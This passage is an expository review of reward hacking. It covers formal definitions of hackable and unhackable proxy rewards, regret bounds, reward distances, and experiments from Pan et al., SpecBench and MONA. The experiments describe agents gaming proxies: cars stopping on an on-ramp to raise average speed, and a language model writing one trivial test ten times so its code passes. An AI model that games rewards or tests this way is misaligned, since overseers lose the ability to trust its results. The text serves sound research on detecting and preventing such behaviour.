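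This extends to the rest of the policy set. If any two policies have the same true return, we can scale down the difference between their visit counts until it fits inside the region. This smaller step doesn't change the true return, so it doesn't change the proxy return either. Because returns are linear in visit counts, the full step also leaves the proxy return unchanged. The two rewards therefore have the same ties, and since they have no reversals, they rank all the policies in the same order.

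*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper about agents that plan with inaccurate models of their environment, proves the same theorem with gradients. At each policy, the true return and the proxy return each have a direction of steepest increase. Unless the two directions coincide, some tiny change to the policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If they coincide throughout an open set of policies, the rewards are equivalent. An optimizer might never make the harmful change, however. If the two directions are less than a right angle apart, a small enough step in the proxy's steepest direction also raises the true return.

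### How equivalent rewards can differ

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterize the rewards that pass when all policies are available. Two rewards put all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by a combination of three changes:

- multiplying the reward by a positive number;
- potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state;
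- redistributing reward among the possible next states without changing the average for any state and action.

As an example of redistribution, suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 2 for one state and 0 for the other is equivalent to a reward of 1 for both. If the first state becomes more likely, the two rewards are no longer equivalent. Skalse and Abate therefore guarantee the same ranking of policies only for the original environment and discount factor.

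Having the same optimal policies is a much weaker relation than ranking all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate prove that every environment, except those with only one state and two actions, has two rewards with exactly the same optimal policies but different rankings. They expect the rankings from such rewards to differ a great deal in typical cases.

### Finite policy sets

The theorem rules out imperfect proxies on any policy set that contains an open set. This covers some naturally restricted sets, such as the policies that take one action with at least 99 percent probability in every state, or the policies that are nearly optimal. The theorem still allows imperfect proxies on finite sets, such as the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment.

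Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 2 states that for every reward on a finite policy set, there is a non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to it but not equivalent to it. If the true reward is non-trivial, we can find such a reward by gradually changing the true reward's values until it becomes its own negative, which reverses every strict comparison between policies. There are finitely many comparisons, so there is a first moment at which a strict one fails. Returns change continuously, so at that moment the two policies are tied and no comparison has been reversed yet. The reward at that moment is therefore unhackable but no longer equivalent to the true reward. The path only has to avoid trivial rewards, which tie all the policies.

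The original theorem required only that two policies in the set have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this isn't enough. Suppose the set contains three policies for the machine from the first section, which work 0, 50 and 100 percent of the time and idle otherwise. Their visit counts for working and idling are (0, 10), (5, 5) and (10, 0), which lie on one line. Any reward's ranking of these policies depends only on whether the reward for working is higher than, lower than or equal to the reward for idling, so a proxy on this set is equivalent to the true reward, a complete reversal of it, or trivial. The corrected theorem therefore requires that the visit counts not all lie on one line.

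The original proof contains an error in counting dimensions. When the visit counts lie on one line, the trivial rewards divide the space of rewards in two, with the true reward on one side and its negative on the other, so every path between them passes through a trivial reward. When the counts don't lie on one line, the trivial rewards form a lower-dimensional set that a path can go around. The 2026 paper describes the correction as minor because the extra condition is easy to satisfy in practice. But the condition excludes every set of two policies, since two points always lie on a line.

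The corrected theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but the construction starts from the true reward, which the designer usually can't write down. The proxy may also rank policies as equal when the designer wants to tell them apart.

### Simplifying a reward

People often choose a proxy because it is simpler than what they want. Skalse and colleagues define a simplification as a reward that keeps all the ties of the original, reverses none of its strict comparisons, and turns at least one of them into a tie. For the cleaning robot, [1, 1, 1] is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2]. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable when the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but it isn't a simplification, because it ranks the attic above the kitchen and the true reward ties them.

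A designer can't always tie two policies without tying others. If a reward ties "clean everything" with "clean everything except the attic", the attic must be worth nothing, so any other two policies that differ only in the attic tie too. Skalse and colleagues picture the eight policies as the corners of a cube, and this simplification flattens the cube into a square.

They study a small environment in more detail. It has a left and a right state, and the agent starts in either with equal probability. At each step, the agent chooses the next state. The discount factor is 0.5, so each policy's discounted visit counts add up to 2. We'll call the four deterministic policies Left (always chooses the left state), Right (always chooses the right state), Stay (never changes state) and Switch (changes state at every step).

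| Policy | Stays left | Left to right | Right to left | Stays right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the Switch row to three times the Stay row gives (3, 1, 1, 3), and so does adding twice the Left row to twice the Right row. Under every reward, therefore,

J(Switch) + 3 · J(Stay) = 2 · J(Left) + 2 · J(Right).

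It follows that the returns of Stay and Switch lie on opposite sides of the midpoint between Left and Right, with Switch three times as far away, unless both are at the midpoint. Four policies can be strictly ordered in 24 ways. The equation excludes the eight orders in which Stay and Switch are both above or both below Left and Right. It also excludes the four in which Stay would have to be farther from the midpoint than Switch, such as Left < Switch < Right < Stay. The remaining 12 are the ones Skalse and colleagues found by computer to be possible.

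The same equation limits which simplifications are possible. Suppose the true reward gives 0 for staying left, 3 for moving right, 1 for moving left and 1 for staying right. The returns are 0.5 for Left, 1 for Stay, 3 for Right and 4 for Switch. If a proxy gives 2 for moving left and is otherwise the same, the returns become 1, 1, 3 and 5. This proxy is a simplification because it ties Left with Stay and keeps the rest of the order. But no simplification can tie Stay with Right and keep Left below them, because the equation would then put Switch below Left instead of at the top. For each of the 12 orders, a reward can tie either of two pairs of policies, but none of the other four pairs, without reversing a pair or tying all the policies.

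Theorem 3 shows that, for any finite policy set, a non-trivial simplification exists exactly when D′ ≤ D − 2. Here D is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the visit counts (1 for a line, 2 for a plane), and D′ is the number of independent directions that connect policies tied under the true reward. A simplification has to keep the existing ties, which leaves D − D′ dimensions in which the reward can vary. With one dimension left, the designer can only stretch, shrink or reverse the true reward. With two or more, the designer can turn it gradually towards its negative and stop at the first new tie, as in the proof of Theorem 2.

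In the two-state environment, the equation puts the four policies in a plane, so D is 2. A reward without ties has D′ = 0 and can be simplified once. The simplified reward has D′ = 1, and its only further simplification is trivial. (Skalse and colleagues define D as the number of linearly independent vectors, which would be 3 here and would wrongly predict another simplification.)

A policy set can also be infinite without containing an open set. Take policies A, B and C with true returns of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy returns of 2, 1 and 1. If the set consists of A and all the mixtures of B and C, the proxy is a simplification, because it gives all those mixtures the same return and gives A a higher one. If the set consists of the mixtures of A with B and of A with C, the proxy is hackable. An equal mixture of A and C has a higher proxy return than a mixture of one-fifth A and four-fifths B (1.5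 against 1.2) but a lower true return (1 against 1.2). Skalse and colleagues have no general rule for such sets.

### Is the standard too strict?

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and therefore unsafe to optimize. They recommend using such rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. They also doubt that a designer can safely specify a narrow task, because a reward for washing dishes is hackable with respect to a reward for everything people value.

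But they concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. Their main complaint is that the definition is symmetric. In every reversed pair, the first policy has a higher proxy return and a lower true return than the second. If training would never find the second policy, its existence does little harm. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it doesn't matter much that its reward would undervalue doing so. The danger is greater when the second policy is simple, because training may find it early, leading people to trust the proxy before training moves on to the first.

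The four-answer example shows that a proxy can count as hackable under the definition even when a particular optimizer doesn't hack it. If D's proxy reward is changed to 0, the same as A's, the proxy is unhackable among the four answers themselves. It becomes hackable when mixtures are included, because an equal mixture of C and D has a higher proxy return than an equal mixture of A and B (1 against 0.5) but a much lower true return (−4 against 0.5). Best-of-n sampling never switches from the A and B mixture to the C and D mixture. With the original starting probabilities, and keeping the first of any tied answers, the mean true reward is about 2 − 0.801ⁿ − 1.02 · 0.501ⁿ, which rises with every additional draw.

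Skalse and colleagues suggest relaxing the definition by either ignoring reversals that lower true return by less than some amount ε or weighting each reversal by the probability of encountering it during training. The second proposal would handle both the dishwashing robot and best-of-n sampling, but it requires knowing which policies an optimizer tends to visit, a requirement the original definition was designed to avoid.

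Ignoring small reversals doesn't require such knowledge, and Skalse and Abate develop a graded standard in a similar spirit. They define a family of distances d between rewards, called STARC metrics. To compute one, remove the differences that shaping and redistribution can produce, rescale both rewards to the same size, and measure how far apart they are. The distance is zero exactly when the rewards are equivalent. For every move from a policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that doesn't lower the proxy return,

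J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (J_max − J_min) · d.

Here J is the true return, J_max and J_min are its highest and lowest possible values, and U is a constant that doesn't depend on the two rewards. A small distance limits how much true return any such move can lose, whatever optimizer makes it. The loss from the worst move also has a lower bound of the same form, so a large distance means that some move loses a lot of true return.

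For the four answers, we compute the distance by subtracting each reward's average, scaling the results to length 1 and taking half the straight-line distance between them. The table shows what happens as D's proxy reward approaches its true reward, with all mixtures allowed.

| Proxy reward of D | Distance from the true reward | Largest true loss without a proxy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 | 12 |
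| 0 | 0.42 | 10 |
| −5 | 0.06 | 1.43 |
| −10 | 0 | 0 |

The proxy that scores D at −5 is hackable, but no optimizer that avoids lowering the proxy return can lose more than 1.43 points of true return, out of a possible 12. This guarantee is useful for an imperfect reward, and it doesn't depend on a particular optimizer or a restricted policy set. But it is a worst-case guarantee. The original proxy is 0.91 away from the true reward, out of a maximum of 1, yet a user who draws thirteen answers still benefits from it. Computing the distance also requires the true reward.

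Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject the ranking standard as clearly too restrictive. They also object that a definition of reward hacking should separate reasonable proxies from rewards that have nothing to do with the goal. For example, optimizing the negative of the true reward lowers the true return, but nobody would call this reward hacking. They instead define proxies and hackability relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. A proxy is hackable if some policy that is optimal for it has a lower true return than the base policy.

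This definition handles both versions of the four-answer example well. Under the starting probabilities, the original proxy has a correlation of about 0.88 with the true reward, so it is a good proxy. It is also hackable, because its optimum, D, is worse than the starting model. The modified version has a correlation of about −0.75 and doesn't count as a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five environments. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and unrestrained optimization produced a lower true return than the base policy. In one of them, a traffic simulator with average speed as the proxy, the self-driving cars blocked a highway on-ramp so that the traffic already on the highway could go faster.

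The drawback is that the judgment of a reward now depends on the base policy. When training starts from that policy, as it commonly does for language models, the definition includes the optimizer's starting point.

### Naming the policy set

An imperfect proxy can also meet the ranking standard outright, but only for a policy set that contains no open set, and someone has to specify that set. For the cleaning robot, the set may follow from the task, for instance if the owner requires a fixed list of rooms, or from limits on the agent, for instance if the robot's software can't randomize.

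*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) takes the set of policies directly from the optimizer. The method starts with an existing reference policy and a flawed proxy reward written by a person. It repeatedly trains a policy on the current proxy, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and the reference policy's, and uses them to correct the proxy. If training finds the exact optimum, and the preferences contain no errors and cover every pair of possible runs, then once a correction no longer changes the trained policy, the repaired reward is unhackable relative to the set containing only the trained policy and the reference policy.

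On such a small set, this means only that the trained policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The result doesn't cover other policies that more training on the same reward might produce. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the effect of more training by optimizing their repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. Performance stayed the same or improved in simulations of traffic control and pandemic policy, but eventually got worse in a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes.

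## Judging a reward by its near-optimal policies

The best-policy test covers too few policies to reject the modified four-answer proxy, while the ranking standard covers so many that almost every proxy fails it. An intermediate standard covers the policies that score almost as well as the best one under the proxy. By this standard, a proxy is aligned to tolerance (ε, δ) if every policy whose proxy return is within ε of the highest has a true regret of at most δ, where regret is how far a policy's true return falls short of the best achievable.

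The modified proxy gives C a reward of 2 and D a reward of 1.9. It would still pass the best-policy test if D's reward were 1.999, but under the new standard the size of C's lead matters. D is within 0.1 of the top and has a true regret of 12, so at ε = 0.1 the proxy fails for any δ below 12. A proxy with harmless imperfections, such as best policies that waste a little time, can pass if δ is large enough to cover them.

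When ε and δ are both zero, the standard is the same as Brown and colleagues' exact test. As ε grows, more policies count as near-optimal, so the worst regret among them cannot fall. ε is an amount of proxy return, so it means little without the proxy's scale. Doubling every proxy reward doubles every shortfall without changing the ranking of policies.

Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, use a similar standard to design rewards. Given an original reward and a list of admissible actions for each state, they look for a small change to the reward after which every deterministic policy within ε of the best takes only admissible actions in the states it visits, and still earns a high return under the original reward. They prove that even finding an approximately best change is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast algorithm that works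 for every environment. Abel and colleagues tried a related but looser condition, which only requires acceptable policies to be near-optimal and better than the rest, and lets the designer choose ε to suit the reward.

### How much regret a small shortfall allows

In a finite environment, if every deterministic policy with the highest proxy return is truly optimal, then policies with nearly the highest proxy return have bounded true regret. Let Δ be the gap between the highest and next highest proxy returns among deterministic policies, and let M be the difference between the highest and lowest true returns.

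Any policy's visit counts are a weighted average of those of deterministic policies, as Karwowski and colleagues state, so its returns are the same weighted average of theirs. Let w be the total weight on deterministic policies that are not optimal under the proxy. Each of these has a proxy return at least Δ below the highest, so

proxy shortfall ≥ w · Δ.

If the shortfall is at most ε, then w is at most ε/Δ. The remaining weight is on truly optimal policies, which add no regret, and the weight w adds at most w · M. Therefore

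regret ≤ w · M ≤ (ε/Δ) · M.

If the proxy's optimal policies have some regret themselves, up to δ₀, the limit becomes δ₀ + (ε/Δ) · M.

Three policies show how weak this guarantee can be.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 1 |
| Y | 0.99 | −9 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |

X is the best policy under both rewards, so fully optimizing the proxy leaves no regret. But Δ is only 0.01 and M is 10, so the regret of a near-optimal policy can be as high as 1,000 times ε. At ε = 0.001, the limit is 1. A policy that follows X 90 percent of the time and Y 10 percent of the time reaches that limit, with a proxy return of 0.999 and a true return of 0. At ε = 0.01, Y counts as near-optimal, and its regret is 10.

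The gap can also make a proxy look worse than it is. If Y's true return were 0.9 and Z's were −9, Δ and M would be the same, and so would the limit of 1,000ε. But Y would now fall 0.1 short of the best true return and 0.01 short of the best proxy return, while Z would fall short by 10 and 1. Both lose ten points of true return per point of proxy return, so any mixture within ε of the best proxy return would have a regret of at most 10ε. Whenever the policies that are optimal under the proxy are also optimal under the true reward, the highest ratio of true loss to proxy loss among the other deterministic policies gives a valid limit, which is never looser than the one from the gap.

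If ε is above zero, every proxy allows some regret unless all policies have the same true return. Let P be the difference between the highest and lowest proxy returns. Mixing the policy with the lowest true return, with weight ε/P, into a policy that is optimal under the proxy lowers the proxy return by at most ε. The mixture's regret is at least (ε/P) · M. For the three policies in the table, this minimum is 10ε, so a proxy with the same range but a perfect ranking would still allow a hundredth of the regret this one allows.

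In larger environments, Δ is often small, because it can't exceed the smallest loss of proxy return that a mistake can cause. A mistake in a state that the agent rarely reaches loses very little proxy return, but it may do serious damage. Banihashem and colleagues calculate the margin needed to rule out such mistakes when actions don't affect which states follow. If the agent spends a share μ of its time in a state, the designer has to make the reward for the chosen action there at least ε/μ higher than the reward for any other. Suppose that the original reward is 1 for an inadmissible action and 0.8 for the only admissible one, and that ε is 0.1 in average reward per step. If the agent is always in this state, the smallest sufficient change sets these rewards to 0.85 and 0.95. If it is there a tenth of the time, they become 0.4 and 1.4.

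This guarantee covers only deterministic policies. With rewards of 0.85 and 0.95, an agent that takes the inadmissible action half the time averages only 0.05 less than the best policy, well within ε.

### Ranking only the best policies

Skalse and colleagues show in their Corollary 2 that it doesn't help to require a proxy to rank only the near-optimal policies correctly. For any ε above zero, if two rewards are non-trivial and unhackable on the set of policies within ε of the best, they are equivalent on that set. They considered this restriction because a good learning algorithm should not end up with a policy that has a low proxy return, so how the proxy ranks such policies might not matter.

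The proof starts with an optimal policy and adds a small probability of choosing an action at random in every state. If that probability is small enough, the policy's return stays within ε of the optimum, even after any sufficiently small further change to the policy. The near-optimal set therefore contains an open set, and the theorem from the previous section applies. Because returns are linear in visit counts, a non-trivial proxy that correctly ranks the policies whose returns are within a millionth of the best must also correctly rank the worst policies.

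A proxy can limit regret without meeting this demand. Suppose that three policies have proxy returns of 1, 0.5 and 0 and true returns of 1, 0 and 0.5. The second policy loses two points of true return per point of proxy return and the third loses half a point, so regret near the top is at most 2ε. At ε = 0.01, that is 0.02. Yet the proxy misranks some policies within this distance of the top:

| Mixture | Proxy return | True return |
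|---|---|---|
| 98.5% first, 1.5% second | 0.9925 | 0.985 |
| 99% first, 1% third | 0.99 | 0.995 |

The proxy gives a higher return to the mixture whose true return is lower, though only by 0.01. This reversal makes the proxy hackable. A proxy fails the ranking standard if it has any reversal, however small, while the (ε, δ) standard only limits how far near-optimal policies fall below the true optimum.

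An unhackable proxy does not always limit regret either. With the cleaning robot's unhackable proxy [1, 1, 0], a robot that skips only the kitchen has a regret of 1 even at ε = 0.

### Distances that limit regret

Computing these limits directly requires the returns of many policies. A distance between two reward functions could give a limit from the rewards alone. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, wanted such a distance because researchers usually evaluated a learned reward by training a policy on it. If the policy behaves badly, the reward or the training could be at fault, and this method doesn't show which. A bad reward can also pass this test. If a reward ranks the best of three states correctly but swaps the other two, an agent trained on it behaves perfectly until the best state becomes unreachable, and then it goes to the worst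 one.

Their distance, called EPIC, takes two steps. The first adds a shaping term to each reward, chosen so that rewards that differ only by potential shaping become identical. The second computes the correlation ρ between the resulting rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. If a policy is optimal under the proxy, its true regret is at most

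16 · K · ‖R‖ · distance / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K is large enough that neither reward's optimal policy makes any transition more than K times as often as the chosen distribution does. For a uniform distribution over 10 states and 4 actions, K may need to be as high as 400. With γ = 0.9, the distance is then multiplied by 64,000 · ‖R‖, so only a tiny distance gives a useful guarantee.

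This result covers only optimal policies (ε = 0). *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proposes a newer distance for data that include few of the possible transitions, but its regret bound also covers only optimal policies.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, prove a bound for all pairs of policies. Theirs are the STARC metrics from the previous section, where any move that doesn't lower the proxy return loses at most U · M · d of true return. A near-optimal policy can have a slightly lower proxy return than the truly optimal policy, so the bound doesn't apply to this pair directly. But we can mix the truly optimal policy with the policy that has the lowest proxy return, giving the latter a weight of ε/P. The mixture's proxy return is then at least ε below the highest, so every near-optimal policy scores at least as high as the mixture. Its true return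 is at most U · M · d below the mixture's, which is at most (ε/P) · M below the best. Therefore

regret ≤ (ε/P + U · d) · M.

This limit doesn't involve the gap Δ. At d = 0, it equals the minimum that every proxy allows.

The distance for X, Y and Z, computed as in the previous section, is 0.84, which reveals the fault that the best-policy test misses. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that almost all pairs of rewards are close to unrelated. It puts the distance between unrelated rewards at about 0.5, but its formula gives 0.71. By either figure, this proxy is further from the true reward than an unrelated reward is.

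But a large distance doesn't prove that near-optimal policies are bad. The proxy with returns of 1, 0.5 and 0 is 0.5 away from its true reward, but its near-optimal policies have regret of at most 2ε. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues describe a small distance as necessary and sufficient for low regret, but they mean the regret of the worst switch between any two policies. Switching from the third policy to the second loses 0.5 of true return, but neither policy is near-optimal.

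They also criticize EPIC for comparing regret with the size of the reward instead of the range of returns. A reward may include a large amount that every policy receives equally, so a loss that is small relative to the reward's size can still be most of the difference in return between the best and worst policies. The drawback of their own metrics is that the distance depends on the environment, while EPIC's doesn't. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for one STARC metric and 0.778 for EPIC, but they measured regret only for optimal policies.

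In larger environments, the distance between rewards must be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far off. In a continuous robotics simulation, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9, on a scale up to 2, between two rewards whose actual distance was 0. The estimates still put the rewards in the expected order, but using them in the formula above would be misleading.

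A simpler bound in *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses the proxy's largest error, e, on any state-action pair. Over H steps without discounting, the visit counts of two policies differ by at most 2H in total, so the proxy's error on the difference between their returns is at most 2He. A policy within ε of the best proxy return therefore has regret of at most ε + 2He. With 100 steps and errors of up to 0.01, the bound is ε + 2. A single badly scored action can make the bound too loose to be useful, even if no good policy would take that action.

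### Testing the policy itself

After training, a designer can also test the policy instead of the reward. Brown and colleagues call a policy ε-value aligned if, from every state, its true return is within ε of the best possible from that state. Their ε corresponds to δ here, since both limit true regret. Their condition is stricter than a limit on average regret. If a policy loses 100 points from a starting state that occurs once in a thousand runs, and nothing from the others, its average regret is 0.1, but it fails their condition for any ε below 100.

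Brown and colleagues prove that two queries can be enough to check this property across every environment with the same states and true reward. The tester must be able to construct any environment and see the robot's whole policy in it, and the robot must perfectly optimize its own reward. They also tried an approximate test in a driving simulation. It checks whether the robot and the human prefer the same trajectories, ignoring pairs whose estimated values differ by less than ε. The best tests were 100 percent accurate with simulated human preferences, while a test from a pilot study with real human preferences was 72 percent accurate.

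Skalse and colleagues note that ε-value alignment and unhackability don't imply each other. A policy trained on a hackable reward can be excellent, but further training on that reward can replace it with a worse policy.

### Where ε comes from

ε is how much of the available proxy return an optimizer may fail to collect. Neither the proxy nor the true reward determines it, so the standard still depends on the optimizer through this one number. Banihashem and colleagues accordingly make ε part of their model of the agent.

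For some optimizers, ε is easy to calculate. Value iteration is a planning method that repeatedly updates an estimate of each state's value. If it stops when no estimate changes by more than θ, the resulting policy is within 2γθ/(1 − γ) of the best, by a standard result. With θ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, ε is about 0.2. For best-of-n sampling on the modified four-answer proxy, the shortfall is 0.1 · 0.999ⁿ + 0.9 · 0.8ⁿ + 0.5ⁿ.

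| n | Proxy shortfall | Largest regret at this shortfall | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.102 | 12 | 11.66 |
| 100 | 0.090 | 10.86 | 10.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 4.41 | 4.41 |
| 5,000 | 0.0007 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A user who can tolerate a regret of 1 needs a shortfall of at most 1/120, which takes 2,484 draws. This calculation uses the highest possible proxy reward, which is usually unknown when a reward model scores free text, so a designer can't tell how far a trained policy falls short of it.

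Another difficulty is that the standard makes stronger optimizers look safer, because a smaller ε never allows more regret. In reward hacking, stronger optimizers are often more dangerous. With the original four-answer proxy, drawing 13 answers leaves a proxy shortfall of 1.04 but a true regret of only 0.21. The standard allows a regret of 12 for this proxy at every ε, including zero, because D has the highest proxy reward. A random policy, such as the one that makes Marklund and colleagues' robot fall over and lie there, can fall far short of the best proxy return, and the standard cannot account for the harm that its incompetence may prevent.

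### Policies that no learner would find

The strict limit on regret also counts every near-optimal policy, including ones the optimizer would never produce. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes the largest gap between proxy and true reward that any policy in a class could produce from the gap that a particular optimizer encounters. The two can differ because maximizing the proxy doesn't generally maximize its gap from the true reward, and because an optimizer may be unable to find some of the policies that its model could represent.

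The policies X, Y and Z show how much this can matter. Suppose they are three answers, and a language model gives Y once in a million times and otherwise gives X and Z about equally often. The best of ten draws is almost always X. It is Z about once in a thousand times, when all ten draws are Z, and Y about twice in a hundred million times. The proxy shortfall is just under 0.001. The standard allows a regret of 1 for that shortfall, but the actual regret is about 0.001.

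But with the modified four-answer proxy, an ordinary optimizer can also reach the limit. From 100 draws onwards, best-of-n sampling returns almost only C and D, the mixture with the most regret for its shortfall. The difference comes from the starting model, which gives D a fifth of the time and Y almost never. Wahi similarly warns that a small change in behaviour can exploit an error in the proxy if the starting model already comes close to doing so.

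To rely on the smaller regret in the ten-draw example, a designer has to know that Y is rare under the starting model, and they can't learn this from the reward or ε. To exclude Y from the standard altogether, they would have to show that the agent cannot produce it.

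## Limits on what the agent can do

Sometimes a designer can show this. If the language model in the four-answer example could give only A, B and C, the proxy would match the true reward on every answer it could give, and would pass every test described so far. If the model could also give D, the same proxy would fail them all. Whether to call the proxy aligned for the weaker model depends on how firm the limit is, since people often keep a reward while they improve the agent.

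### Nine flawed proxies

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of what happens when such limits loosen. They wrote nine flawed proxies for the true reward across four simulated environments: traffic control, the response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and scored the resulting policies with the true reward. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks scored lower on the true reward. In four of those five cases, the drop was abrupt because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour beyond a certain network size.

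One abrupt drop occurred in the simulated highway on-ramp that Laidlaw and colleagues later used to test their definition. The network controls the acceleration of some cars, and a model of human driving controls the others. The true reward penalizes long commutes, while the proxy rewards high average speed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a version in which the two rewards differ only in this term, which has a weight of 1. Both rewards also include smooth acceleration, with a weight of 1, and the distance between cars, with a weight of 0.1. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped their car on the ramp.

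Stopping a car from merging can raise the average speed. Suppose 19 cars on the highway travel at 30 metres per second. If a twentieth car merges, all 20 drive at 25, so the average is 25. If the twentieth car is stopped instead, the average is 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5, but its passengers never arrive. Pan and colleagues classified 23 of their policies for this proxy as either clearly acceptable or clearly problematic, and 7 of the 23 were problematic.

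In the diabetes simulation, the agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes based on the last four hours of glucose readings and doses. The proxy reward is a medical measure of risk. The true reward is the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits, which might be what matters most to a patient who struggles to afford insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. A patient who cared only about health would consider this an improvement, so whether this case counts as misalignment depends on whose wishes the true reward represents.

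Pan and colleagues also varied other limits while keeping the proxy fixed:

- In the traffic simulation, they rounded the agent's accelerations. Finer control left the proxy reward roughly constant and lowered the true reward.
- In the COVID simulation, the agent adjusts social distancing rules, and the proxy ignores their political cost. More random testing gave the agent better information, and it earned similar proxy reward but slightly less true reward.
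- In Riverraid, the proxy put too little weight on smooth flying. Longer training raised both rewards at first, then lowered the true one.

Larger networks did no harm with what appears to be the same Riverraid proxy, so a reward can keep working under one kind of improvement in the agent and fail under another. With a different Riverraid proxy, which rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points, which were the true reward.

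These proxies weren't obviously bad. Pan and colleagues ran policies 30 times each and correlated the proxy and true rewards across the runs. Of the four environments they tested this way, only the merging cars showed a negative correlation. In the other three, the correlation was positive and stayed high after training, even where reward hacking occurred. But this correlation compares runs of one policy, while hacking happens when the agent changes its policy. Even the sign can depend on the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for average speed under human-like driving, although they compared individual moments instead of whole runs.

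An abrupt drop also means that tests on a weaker agent may give no warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect problematic policies by comparing their action probabilities with those of a small, trusted network. Each detector they reported did poorly on at least one task, where it gave the problematic policy a higher anomaly score than the acceptable policy in less than 60 percent of comparisons, when guessing would achieve 50 percent.

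### When more capability helps

Later experiments with language models give conflicting evidence on whether reward hacking depends on model size. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained models with up to 14 billion parameters. Training reliably raised the visible reward but didn't improve a hidden measure of safety, and sometimes worsened it. Larger models showed the same pattern. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found visible hacking only in sufficiently large models, a threshold that resembles the abrupt drops in Pan and colleagues' results. Those models also showed measurable signs of understanding the evaluator and how to exploit it.

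*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in coding agents working on long tasks. It compared the agents' scores on tests they could see with those on held-out tests. Almost all the models did well on the visible tests, but the gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models. Even the strongest had some gap.

The rewards may explain much of the difference. In SpecBench, a program that fully meets the specification should pass both sets of tests, so an agent can earn the full proxy reward without cheating, and a more skilled agent is more likely to do so. On the highway, stopping the car earns more proxy reward than merging, so a more skilled agent has an incentive to stop.

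In the four-answer example, adding D makes the original proxy fail the best-policy test. If we then add a fifth answer, E, with a proxy reward of 4 and a true reward of 5, the proxy passes again because E is the best answer under both rewards. Enlarging the policy set can therefore make a proxy fail this test or pass it. Under the ranking standard, however, a hackable proxy remains hackable, because any pair of policies it ranks in the wrong order is still in the larger set.

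### Shortening the horizon

Designers can also limit an agent deliberately. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, restricts how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, targets reward hacks that require at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action if it leads to high reward now or later. In each state, it tries to maximize

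immediate reward + expected later rewards.

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be:

immediate reward + approval.

During training, the agent still acts through the whole task. The overseer scores each action without seeing what it led to. The training program then cuts the run into single steps, adds the overseer's score to each step's reward, and updates the policy on each step separately. An early action therefore gets no credit for making a later reward easier to obtain. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer approves of the plan's individual steps.

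Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes code that has to pass them. A second model scores each test for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem the tests cover. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the agent earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

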